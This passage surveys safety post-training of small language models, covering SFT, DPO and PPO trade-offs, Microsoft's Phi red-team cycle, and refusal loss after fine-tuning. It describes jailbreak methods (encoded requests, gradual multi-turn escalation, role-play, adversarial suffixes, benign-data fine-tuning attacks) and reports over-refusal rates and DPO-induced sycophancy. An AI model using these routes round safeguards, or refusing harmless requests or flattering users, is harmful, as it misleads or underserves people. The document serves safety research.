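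PPO training can also make a model too cautious. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, found that false refusals rose steeply when they let the KL divergence go above 6. A reward model that has seen many preferred refusals may score refusals highly even when they are unwarranted, and a loose KL penalty allows the model being trained to exploit that error.

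DPO comes from the same objective. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Substituting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss. In this sense, a model trained with DPO serves as its own reward model.

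In practice the two methods can still fail differently. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In RLHF the model keeps producing new answers, so if probability drifts towards a harmful third answer outside the pair, that answer will appear in the samples and the reward model can give it a low score. RLHF with PPO is more complicated, because in addition to the two copies of the language model it needs the reward model and usually a value model, which estimates the reward an unfinished answer will earn. DPO appeals to small teams largely because it avoids this complexity.

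### Why the stages come in this order

The formula for the optimum shows why SFT goes first. Suppose a pretrained model refuses a request with probability 0.001 instead of 0.6. With the same reward gap of 1 and β of 0.5, RLHF could raise that to only about 0.007. In a real run, the model might never produce a refusal for the reward model to score. SFT can raise even a near-zero probability because the developer supplies the answer.

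A reward model can select a refusal only if there is one among the answers it is given, as an experiment by Janiak and colleagues illustrates. They took a LLaMA-7B model whose SFT data contained no safety examples, had it write 16 answers to each harmful request, and used a reward model to choose the best one. On the hardest of their three test sets, at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, the model alone gave harmful answers 91.4% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 reduced this only to 88.1%. At a higher temperature, where the 16 answers varied more, it reduced the rate from 91.3% to 73.9%.

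The effect of DPO also depends on the model it starts from. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports more than 300 experiments with SFT and DPO on 7-billion-parameter models, using LoRA and a more memory-efficient variant, QLoRA. One safety measure was a classifier's score for answers to 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. Higher scores are safer. DPO on harmlessness pairs raised the score of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, from 1.27 to 3.52, but the same training lowered the score of the pretrained Mistral-7B from 1.26 to −3.70. SFT raised the scores to 1.98 and 1.86 respectively. The paper recommends doing SFT before DPO.

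InstructGPT used SFT, then reward model training, then PPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), two openly documented post-training projects, both use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

A later stage can also undo an earlier one. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models with SFT on 100,000 examples that included refusals, then with DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset. In the version whose pretraining had ended on ordinary web text, DPO lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32 percentage points, averaged over three test sets. A lower learning rate made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The DPO loss did not reward refusing, so it did nothing to preserve the refusals learned during SFT.

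Larger projects also include safety data in the preference stage, but their models may still end up less safe than they were after SFT. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% after pretraining and 3.0% after SFT. DPO raised the rate, and it was 3.9% in the final model, after reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, another test set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and ended at 9.8%. The pattern was similar for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Its average safety score, where higher is better, was 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after reinforcement learning.

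Each stage used different data, so these figures don't prove that DPO itself was responsible. The DPO data did include safety pairs, so a complete lack of them wasn't the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the OLMo 3 data mixture, lists 10,957 examples from the safety dataset CoCoNot among 2.1 million for SFT (about 0.5%) and 2,203 among 150,000 pairs for DPO (about 1.5%). The last checkpoint may not be the safest, so it is useful for developers to save and test the model after every stage.

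### Trading helpfulness against harmlessness

Preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. In an extreme case from *A Deep Dive*, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a safety score of 3.52 after DPO on harmlessness pairs alone and 2.17 after DPO on helpfulness pairs alone. After DPO on a mixture of the two, it scored −0.03, which was worse than before this training. The paper suggests that this happened because similar prompts had conflicting preferred answers. Both sets came from BeaverTails, where the "helpful" answer is the one annotators judged better and the "harmless" answer is one they labelled safe.

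The preference stage can still include ordinary requests. Training the model to refuse a request for a burglary guide is consistent with training it to fully answer a request for a guide to door locks. Preference pairs conflict when they reward opposite treatment of the same kind of request.

Even consistent preference pairs can have unpredictable effects. Zbib and colleagues applied DPO to their Arabic models after SFT, using 10,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones. The preferred response was a refusal for the harmful prompts and a helpful answer over a refusal for the harmless ones.

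| Model | Harmless prompts refused: SFT | Then DPO | Harmful prompts refused: SFT | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

DPO made three models more permissive and one more cautious, and none improved on both measures. Zbib and colleagues conclude that a developer should decide what balance of errors is acceptable, then keep a training stage only if it moves the model closer to that balance. Raising the target for refusing harmful prompts from 90% to 95% increased refusals of harmless ones by 8 to 23 percentage points, and no version of Fanar they tested reached 95%.

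In RLHF, the developer can set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in the reward. A single reward model trained on both kinds of preference sets this balance implicitly. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that Latif and colleagues discuss, scores helpfulness and harm separately, then balances them with a Lagrange multiplier. This is a weight on the harm score that rises during training while the model is above the developer's limit on harm and falls while it is below.

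### Automatic checks in place of human feedback

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution, and the mark is the reward, without using a reward model or human preferences. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

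Such rewards depend on correctness, so they can affect refusals only as a side effect, though that effect may be large. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach their 1-billion-parameter model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, and the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 17 percentage points.

OLMo 3 also comes in experimental versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues found that the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 10.3% for the version trained on following instructions, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. Reinforcement learning without SFT can therefore make a model much safer or clearly less safe than it was after pretraining, depending on the task.

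A program can't check whether a refusal was appropriate as easily as it can check arithmetic, so developers who want a safety reward often use a judge model. Latif and colleagues designed such a reward for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a harmless request, the reward rises from 0 to 1 with the helpfulness of the answer. For a harmful one, it rises with safety, with three quarters of the weight on the final answer and one quarter on the reasoning. The reasoning counts because anyone who runs an open model can read it. A model that refused everything would earn the full reward on harmful requests and nothing on harmless ones. A response with no final answer earns 0.

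The model also answered some prompts unsafely every time. If every answer in a group is equally bad, none is above average, so the model can't learn from them. During training, they therefore added an instruction to assess each request and refuse harmful ones, and they removed that instruction for testing.

Models have also replaced people in much of the preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for half of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged the other half. The study found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Preference pairs can change a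 behaviour they are not about, which may partly explain why refusals get worse in the same stage.

### Comparing the methods on small models

The comparison with the smallest model is *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025). It used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and OPT-350M, a Meta model well below the usual size of a small language model.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
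|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

The abstract describes the combination as best on all metrics, but SFT alone scored higher for harmlessness. The evidence for both claims is weak. Each figure is based on 50 prompts, so the gap between 48% and 44% is two answers. SFT also ran for two passes over the data, while DPO used LoRA and ran for one. A reward model scored harmlessness from answers of at most 50 tokens. The large gain in helpfulness is more believable than any ranking of the methods by safety.

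In a more informative comparison, Janiak and colleagues started from their LLaMA-7B model without safety data and trained separate versions with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on the same mixture of general instructions and safety preferences. KTO is the label-based method from the Singlish study. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. The figures are the share of harmful requests that each version wrongly accepted, with answers generated at low temperature.

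| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (source of the training data) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO all looked adequate on prompts from the same source as the training data. On the other two test sets, DPO and PPO still refused most harmful requests, but KTO and ORPO accepted between a third and a half of those in DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on prompts like the training data would have missed this difference. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO generalises poorly because of the SFT term in its loss.

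The results are weak evidence about SFT as a safety method, because the SFT model's training data contained no refusals. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, which was trained on refusals, was the safest Instruct version that Latif and colleagues measured. The false refusal rates were low, at most 2.2% for any method at low temperature, but they were measured on ordinary instructions and not on harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal is most likely.

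Neither DPO nor PPO had clearly better safety figures, and the two models differed more in style. The DPO model tended to write longer answers than the PPO model. The extra length made its refusals more constructive, with safe alternatives, but also made its replies to ordinary requests wordier.

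## Testing each version and repairing what fails before release

Developers test a model repeatedly and train it again on the failures, because a later training stage can weaken refusals that an earlier one taught. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft did this for Phi-3, a 2024 family of small models called mini (3.8 billion parameters), small (7 billion) and medium (14 billion). Microsoft calls the process a "break-fix" cycle, in which one team attacks the model, another trains it on the failures, and the first team then attacks the new version.

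### The five steps of the cycle

1. The training team collects safety data from public datasets and creates new examples that target failures from earlier rounds.
2. It trains the model with SFT and DPO, mixing the safety data with ordinary data in both stages.
3. It runs automated tests of safety and general quality, and picks the best versions as candidates for release.
4. A separate red team, a group that looks for weaknesses by attacking a system, tries to get harmful content out of the candidates.
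5. The team works out from both sets of results which weaknesses remain, and these determine the data for the next round.

Steps 2 and 3 also form a smaller loop. The training team tried different data mixtures and used automated tests to narrow down the resulting models before giving one to the red team. This makes sense because a red team's time is limited and a program can rerun a benchmark overnight.

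The public data included HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. Since the preferred answers in HH-RLHF are often poor refusals, Microsoft had GPT-4 write new answers for some of the public data. Microsoft also turned questions into instructions, as Bianchi and colleagues had done. It used data about the red team's findings in SFT or DPO, whichever worked better. Microsoft doesn't disclose the number of safety examples, their share of the mixture or the number of rounds, so another developer can follow the general procedure but can't reproduce it exactly.

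### Four kinds of attack

Microsoft's red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training. It looked for hate speech, sexual content, violence, unfairness and bias, help with phishing and other cyberattacks, and harmful content about current events. These categories came from a company-wide standard and did not necessarily match the ones in the training data, which makes the test harder.

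The team imagined two kinds of user and tested each with single prompts and with conversations of five or eight turns.

| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Asks for harmful content directly | A GPT-4 bot keeps asking for harmful content |
| Intermediate | Hides the same request in a simple code, or adds a well-known jailbreak | Gets the model to answer "yes" several times before the harmful request, or starts with harmless requests and escalates |

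The gradual escalation in the last cell resembles a published attack called Crescendo. The red team carried out such attacks by hand and automated much of the rest with PyRIT, an open-source Microsoft toolkit that can generate prompts, encode them, run conversations and score the answers. People then checked the scores and corrected any that were wrong.

None of the four scenarios changes the model's weights, so they test only whether Phi-3 is safe at release. The team ran the same attacks on Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 Instruct, but Microsoft gives no figures for that comparison.

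### The 75% reduction

Microsoft measured the effect of the whole cycle by giving the red team's prompts to the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds. Harmful output fell by 75% on average across the harm categories. Microsoft cautions that ordinary users would see harmful answers less often than in these tests, both before and after the safety training, because the red team designed its prompts to provoke them.

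The comparison is between models with and without safety training, so it can't show that repeating the cycle was better than training once. A fair test would need a version trained on the same amount of safety data in a single round. Microsoft's claim that the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round typically can is plausible, but the company doesn't publish that comparison.

The choice of prompts may also make the result look better than it is. The training team created data in response to the red team's findings, and Microsoft doesn't say whether any of those findings came from the prompts behind the 75% figure. If so, part of the improvement may come from fixing those particular failures, and new attacks would succeed more often than the figure suggests. A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some of the red team's prompts at the start and never using them to choose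 training data.

The figure also leaves out over-refusal, which Microsoft measured separately.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts

XSTest measures both kinds of error. It has 200 unsafe prompts, which most models should refuse, and 250 safe ones, many of which look dangerous. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives the results as rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Parameters | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
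|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 158 | 31 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 8 billion | 163 | 6 |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 191 | 54 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 193 | 66 |

Even after the break-fix cycle, Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 50 of the 200 unsafe prompts and refused almost a quarter of the safe ones. Phi-3-small refused 43 more unsafe prompts and only 8 more safe ones, which many developers would consider a good trade-off.

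Microsoft sees a trade-off across all the models: those that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. This is broadly true, but Llama-3-Instruct did better than both Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium on both measures. Microsoft says it slightly outperformed Phi-3-medium. That is fair for harmful prompts, where a gap of five could easily be due to chance, but Phi-3-medium refused about five times as many harmless prompts as Llama-3-Instruct. A small model can therefore refuse most harmful prompts without refusing many harmless ones, and the Phi-3 models had room to improve.

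How much safer Phi-3 looks than Phi-2 depends heavily on the test. In another of Microsoft's tests, GPT-4 played an adversarial user trying to talk each model into breaking its rules. The defect rate, the share of responses at or above a chosen level of harm, was 15.0% for Phi-2 and 12.3% for Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini was only slightly safer by that measure, but on XSTest it refused 50 times as many unsafe prompts as Phi-2.

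The conversations probably measure something different. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a later version of this test that covers topics such as violence, illegal advice, leaking the model's instructions and promoting popular conspiracy theories. That version counts any response that scores at least 1 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, so a mildly bad answer counts as much as a severe one.

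Some safety benchmarks don't measure refusals. ToxiGen, for instance, tests whether a model can recognise hateful text. Of the six models Microsoft compared, Gemma had the lowest ToxiGen score (0.572) but refused 191 of the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts, while Phi-3-medium had the highest score (0.855) and refused 158. A model that is good at labelling harmful text may still produce it when asked, so a recognition test cannot replace a test of the model's own answers.

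### Later Phi models on the same test

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives XSTest results for two successors to Phi-3-mini; all three models have 3.8 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-mini refused 174 unsafe prompts and 53 safe ones, and Phi-4-mini refused 187 unsafe and 52 safe. Phi-3-mini had refused 150 unsafe and 58 safe, so both successors were clearly better at refusing harmful requests, with little change in over-refusal. Llama-3.2-3B refused 185 unsafe prompts and 39 safe ones, so it was about as good as Phi-4-mini on unsafe prompts and somewhat better on safe ones.

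Small differences in XSTest results may not reflect real differences between models, as the results for Phi-4-Multimodal suggest. Microsoft built this model by adding LoRA modules for images and audio to Phi-4-mini while keeping the original weights frozen, and states that performance on text alone is unchanged. But Phi-4-Multimodal refused 66 safe prompts, 14 more than Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft interprets as slightly more caution. If the two models behave identically on text, the difference must come from how the tests were run, for example from randomness in generating answers or a different prompt format. The other possibility is that an adapter was active during the test and affected the answers.

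Scores from different test suites are even harder to compare. Phi-3.5-mini had a jailbreak defect rate of 11.9% in Microsoft's 2024 results and 7.5% in its 2025 results. The model had not changed, but Microsoft had switched to a tool with different conversations and scoring. Anyone tracking progress over several rounds should therefore keep the test fixed, or retest the old versions whenever it changes.

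### Other languages

Microsoft didn't train the original Phi-3 models on curated multilingual data, so the red team tested them only in English. In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE, which support more languages. Phi-3.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its expert networks for each token.

Fluent speakers tested Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, using translated requests, well-known jailbreaks and role-playing over several turns. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted the jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English, but the amount of harmful content did not differ significantly between languages. It often refused in English even when the request was in another language, which is safe but not very helpful to someone who can't read English.

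Automated tests covered more languages. On XSafety, which has about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% of them in German, 87.4% in French, 69.1% in Chinese and 60.0% in Japanese. Yet Japanese and French had the same rate of clearly harmful responses, 1.0%, in conversations where GPT-4 asked for harmful content. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, so a low refusal rate is a reason to read the answers before adding training data.

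For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft used GPT-4o-mini to translate its safety data into seven other languages and verified the translations. The defect rates in the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* suggest that this worked. The average rate across the seven languages fell from 6.6% for Phi-3.5-mini to 3.9% for Phi-4-mini, while the English rate fell only from 4.0% to 3.75%. Other parts of the training also changed between the two models, so the translations may not account for all of the improvement. Chinese remained the weakest language, at 6.25%.

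Translated data may miss harmful requests that depend on local knowledge. Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* model card describes a red-team exercise in eight languages, including Arabic, Thai and Russian. The model resisted jailbreaks in all eight, but prompts written for a particular language and its cultural context could still produce harmful content.

### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

Phi-3.5-MoE was most vulnerable to role-playing over several turns, which the red team used to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech out of the model in every language they tested. The red team also tried scenarios specific to Dutch and Chinese culture, but the model produced similar content when they prompted it in English, so the problem was with long conversations in general.

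Phi-4-mini did very well against known jailbreaks. In the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, GPT-4o acted as the adversarial user, first sending ordinary harmful prompts and then adding known jailbreaks before those prompts.

| Model | Defect rate without jailbreaks | Defect rate with known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 8.0% |
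| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.25% | 14.0% |

Adding a jailbreak made Phi-4-mini *less* likely to give a harmful answer. According to Microsoft, the model seems to detect the jailbreak and become more careful. That would help against jailbreaks that people copy from the internet, but less against an attack with no recognisable jailbreak text, such as a conversation that begins innocently and slowly changes direction.

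The red team's findings fit this explanation. According to Microsoft, Phi-4-mini may be more susceptible to longer, multi-turn jailbreaks, in English and in other languages. So the weakness found in Phi-3.5-MoE remained when Phi-4-mini was released in February 2025, although the score for known jailbreaks had improved greatly. A team that chose its release candidates by that score alone would have had no reason to work on longer conversations.

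The larger Phi-4 model, with 14 billion parameters, went through a two-week red-team exercise before its release in December 2024. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* states that the red team found several risky behaviours, which further safety training addressed, but it doesn't list them. The team also tried adversarial suffixes, which are odd-looking strings of text that an algorithm finds by searching for ones that make a model comply. Suffixes found on Phi-3-medium did not work on Phi-4, but this tests only whether existing suffixes transfer between models. Someone who has downloaded Phi-4 can run the search on Phi-4 itself.

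### What Microsoft discloses about each training stage

The names of the training methods change from one Phi model to the next. For Phi-3, Microsoft lists SFT and DPO. Microsoft Research's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024) lists SFT and "iterative DPO", which meant two rounds of DPO. For Phi-4-mini, NVIDIA's copy of the model card lists SFT, DPO and RLHF.

That sequence is only weak evidence that Microsoft added RLHF for Phi-4-mini. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's page and the one on Microsoft's own card mention only SFT and DPO. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* describes the safety approach as "almost identical" to Phi-3's, apart from the translated data, and its safety section describes no reward model or reinforcement learning. Microsoft may have used RLHF without describing it, or may have used the term loosely for any training on preference data, including DPO.

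Phi-4 has the most detailed recipe. SFT used about 8 billion tokens of data that included safety examples. The first DPO round used pivotal token search, which finds single tokens that greatly change the chance of a correct answer and builds preference pairs from them. This suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of full answers. The answers came from Phi-4 and two GPT-4 models, and GPT-4o scored them for accuracy, style and detail.

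Microsoft says safety and hallucination data together made up 1–5% of each DPO round. In the second round they came to 43,842 pairs, but Microsoft doesn't say how many were for safety and how many taught the model to admit that it doesn't know something. It also doesn't explain how the judge compared a refusal with a harmful answer. Accuracy, style and detail are poor criteria for that choice, since a detailed burglary guide might beat a short refusal on all three, but the safety pairs may have followed different rules.

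The *Phi-4 Technical Report* compares the model after SFT, after each kind of DPO alone and after both, to show what each stage contributed. Scores on graduate-level science questions, for example, rose from 47.3 after SFT to 56.1 after both rounds of DPO. Microsoft ran safety tests on the finished model, but none of the 12 benchmarks in the stage-by-stage comparison measures refusals of harmful requests, so an outsider can't tell whether DPO made Phi-4 safer or less safe than it was after SFT.

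The finished model was safer than Phi-3-medium on some tests but not all. The defect rate in jailbreak conversations fell from 11.1% to 7.3%, and the rate of reproducing protected content such as songs and books fell from 25.1% to 12.1%. But when the simulated user asked for harmful content, the rate of clearly harmful responses rose from 1.0% to 3.6%, higher than the original Mistral 7B's 2.6%. Safety scores after each stage might have shown where this increase began.

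### The 2026 vision model

Safety training has not become more elaborate in every newer Phi model. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter model that takes text and images. It is built from Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 trained to reason before answering. Microsoft's model card, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), describes safety training by SFT and does not mention DPO or RLHF.

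The training had three stages. The first trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. The second trained the whole model on 62.8 million examples, mostly of ordinary visual tasks such as reading charts and solving mathematics problems from diagrams. The third used 3.2 million examples of long documents, multiple images and safety, with a much lower learning rate. Its safety data included the public datasets Hateful Memes, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and WildGuard. Aneja and colleagues do not state how many of the 3.2 million examples were about safety.

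This is in effect further fine-tuning by the original developer. Microsoft took a language model that had already had safety training, trained it heavily on other tasks, including visual ones, and added safety data at the end. Aneja and colleagues report scores only for the finished model, which had a defect rate of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. Without scores from before and after the visual training, it is unclear how much that training reduced safety and how much the final stage restored.

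The higher rate for images suggests that refusals of written requests may not extend fully to requests that include pictures. The two figures are otherwise hard to interpret because they are reported without a comparison model, the number of prompts or a measure of over-refusal, and the red teaming described is automated. Phi-3's documentation from two years earlier gives more information on all of these points.

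### Olmo 3 and Gemma 4

Olmo 3 7B's developers published its training data and a checkpoint after each stage of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues were therefore able to compare versions, and they found that the SFT version gave fewer unsafe answers than the final one. Nobody outside Microsoft could have made this comparison for Phi-4.

| Model | Methods named for post-training | Safety data disclosed | Safety scores by stage |
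|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | SFT, DPO | Some datasets, no counts | None |
| Phi-4 | SFT, two rounds of DPO | 43,842 pairs in the second DPO round, including hallucination data | None |
| Phi-4-mini | SFT, DPO, and RLHF in one version of the card | Some datasets, no counts | None |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision | SFT | Four named datasets, no counts | None |
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Published training data | Measured by outside researchers |

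Disclosure lets someone who wants to improve Olmo 3 7B see which stage to work on, or start from the SFT checkpoint, though a model with more disclosure is not necessarily safer.

Google's Gemma models are closer to Phi in this respect. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists five sizes, and the smallest two, E2B and E4B, can run offline on phones and hobbyist computers. Google describes its safety process for the models as rigorous. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card lists the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so others can test and fine-tune the models. But Google has traditionally released Gemma's weights without the post-training data, and outsiders would need the intermediate versions to trace a finished model's refusals to a training stage.

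### Advice to developers who fine-tune

Microsoft expects other developers to take on some of the responsibility for safety. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* advises them to fine-tune the models for their own use case and safety requirements, and to consider additional safeguards. These include classifiers that check the user's request or the model's answer, carefully written prompts, and guidance for users on interpreting the model's output. The paper also tells them to run their own evaluations and add safeguards during further fine-tuning and deployment.

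The later model cards give similar advice. Microsoft Research recommends a filtering service such as Azure AI Content Safety for Phi-4. For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft encourages fine-tuning alongside safeguards for the languages involved, and suggests limiting the number of turns in a conversation. Its stated reason for the limit is that answers can become repetitive or inconsistent in very long chats, but shorter conversations would also leave fewer turns for a multi-turn jailbreak.

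A separate classifier is a sensible safeguard for a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning the language model doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier can still block a harmful answer after the model has stopped refusing. But it needs extra memory and computing time, which may be scarce on a phone, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can remove the classifier.

In its Phi-3 advice, Microsoft presents further fine-tuning as a way to close safety gaps and doesn't warn that it can open new ones. Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. But Microsoft reports no safety test of a Phi-3 model after further fine-tuning, so a developer who follows the advice has no estimate of how many of the 150 refusals that Phi-3-mini gave on XSTest will remain. XSTest and PyRIT are public, so the developer can at least repeat some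 of Microsoft's tests on the fine-tuned model.

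## How much safety is lost when a released model is fine-tuned

In tests of other small models, some lost no safety in further fine-tuning, while others answered most harmful requests after 25 small changes to their weights. The training method and the kind of data account for much of the difference.

### The first measurements

In 2023, Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on these requests before and after fine-tuning the models on harmless data. They fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters with Meta's official settings, which were one pass over the data, a batch size of 128 examples per weight update, and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. One pass over Alpaca, a harmless dataset of about 52,000 examples, took roughly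 400 updates.

| Training data | Harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | – |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request. The researchers kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training, so the prompts can't explain the increases.

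These losses were serious but partial. Training the same Llama model on 100 openly harmful examples raised its rate to 80.0%, about five times the rate after training on Alpaca. Whichever harmless dataset they were trained on, both models complied with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more often than with other kinds of harmful request.

A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over the data did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% after one pass over Alpaca, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues suspect that the longer training made the model worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

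### Large losses after 25 updates

Guo and colleagues ran a broader experiment in 2026 with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned three versions of each: the model as released, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. The larger set paired harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF with refusals that GPT-4o wrote.

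They then trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and averaged the results of two runs. They tested safety on HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests from the 2023 study, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the responses.

The smallest of these runs is very short. Five passes over 100 examples make 500 examples in total, and at 20 examples per update that is 25 updates. With 5,000 examples there are 1,250. The attack success rates after full-parameter fine-tuning were:

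| Starting model | Before | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 66.9% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 79.6% |
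| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 67.8% |

Almost all the damage came in the first 25 updates. Fifty times as much data usually left the rate about the same or lower.

The extra safety training gave little protection. After fine-tuning, both models did worse in every column with 256 extra examples than with none. With 10,000, Llama did somewhat better than the released version, while Qwen did better in some columns and worse in others. Differences of a few points mean little with only two runs each, because the seed alone can change a result by more than that.

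DPO was no more durable than SFT. Guo and colleagues used it to train a Llama version on safety preference pairs, which brought attack success to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 67.0%, and fine-tuning on 5,000 raised it to 67.9%. They did not test RLHF. Cao and colleagues' results partly fill this gap, because they fine-tuned models whose developers had used different methods, such as SFT and DPO for Llama 3.1 and distillation followed by reinforcement learning for Gemma 3. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all seven chat models in their main experiment, so none of the methods made a model immune. The models differ in too many other ways to show which method lasts longest.

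The training settings may partly explain why the loss was so much larger than the 16.1% from 2023. When Qi and colleagues attacked Llama 2 with harmful examples, they made five passes with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 10. Guo and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes, with a batch size of 20, and call their procedure a "benign data attack". Meta's settings for Llama 2 call for one pass, bigger batches and a learning rate less than half as high. The scoring also differed, since the 2023 harmfulness rate counts only answers with the worst possible score.

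Still, a lower learning rate is not enough to keep a model safe. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the same Llama 3.1 model, training all the weights at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for one pass over 1,600 Alpaca examples in batches of 8. The copies complied with 74% to 83% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for the original.

### Choosing gentler examples and changing the test

Some researchers attribute the loss of safety to a few unusual examples in otherwise harmless datasets. A harmless training example can change a model's weights in much the same direction as a harmful one. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by this kind of risk, then trained the three Llama versions on the 100 examples that each method rated safest.

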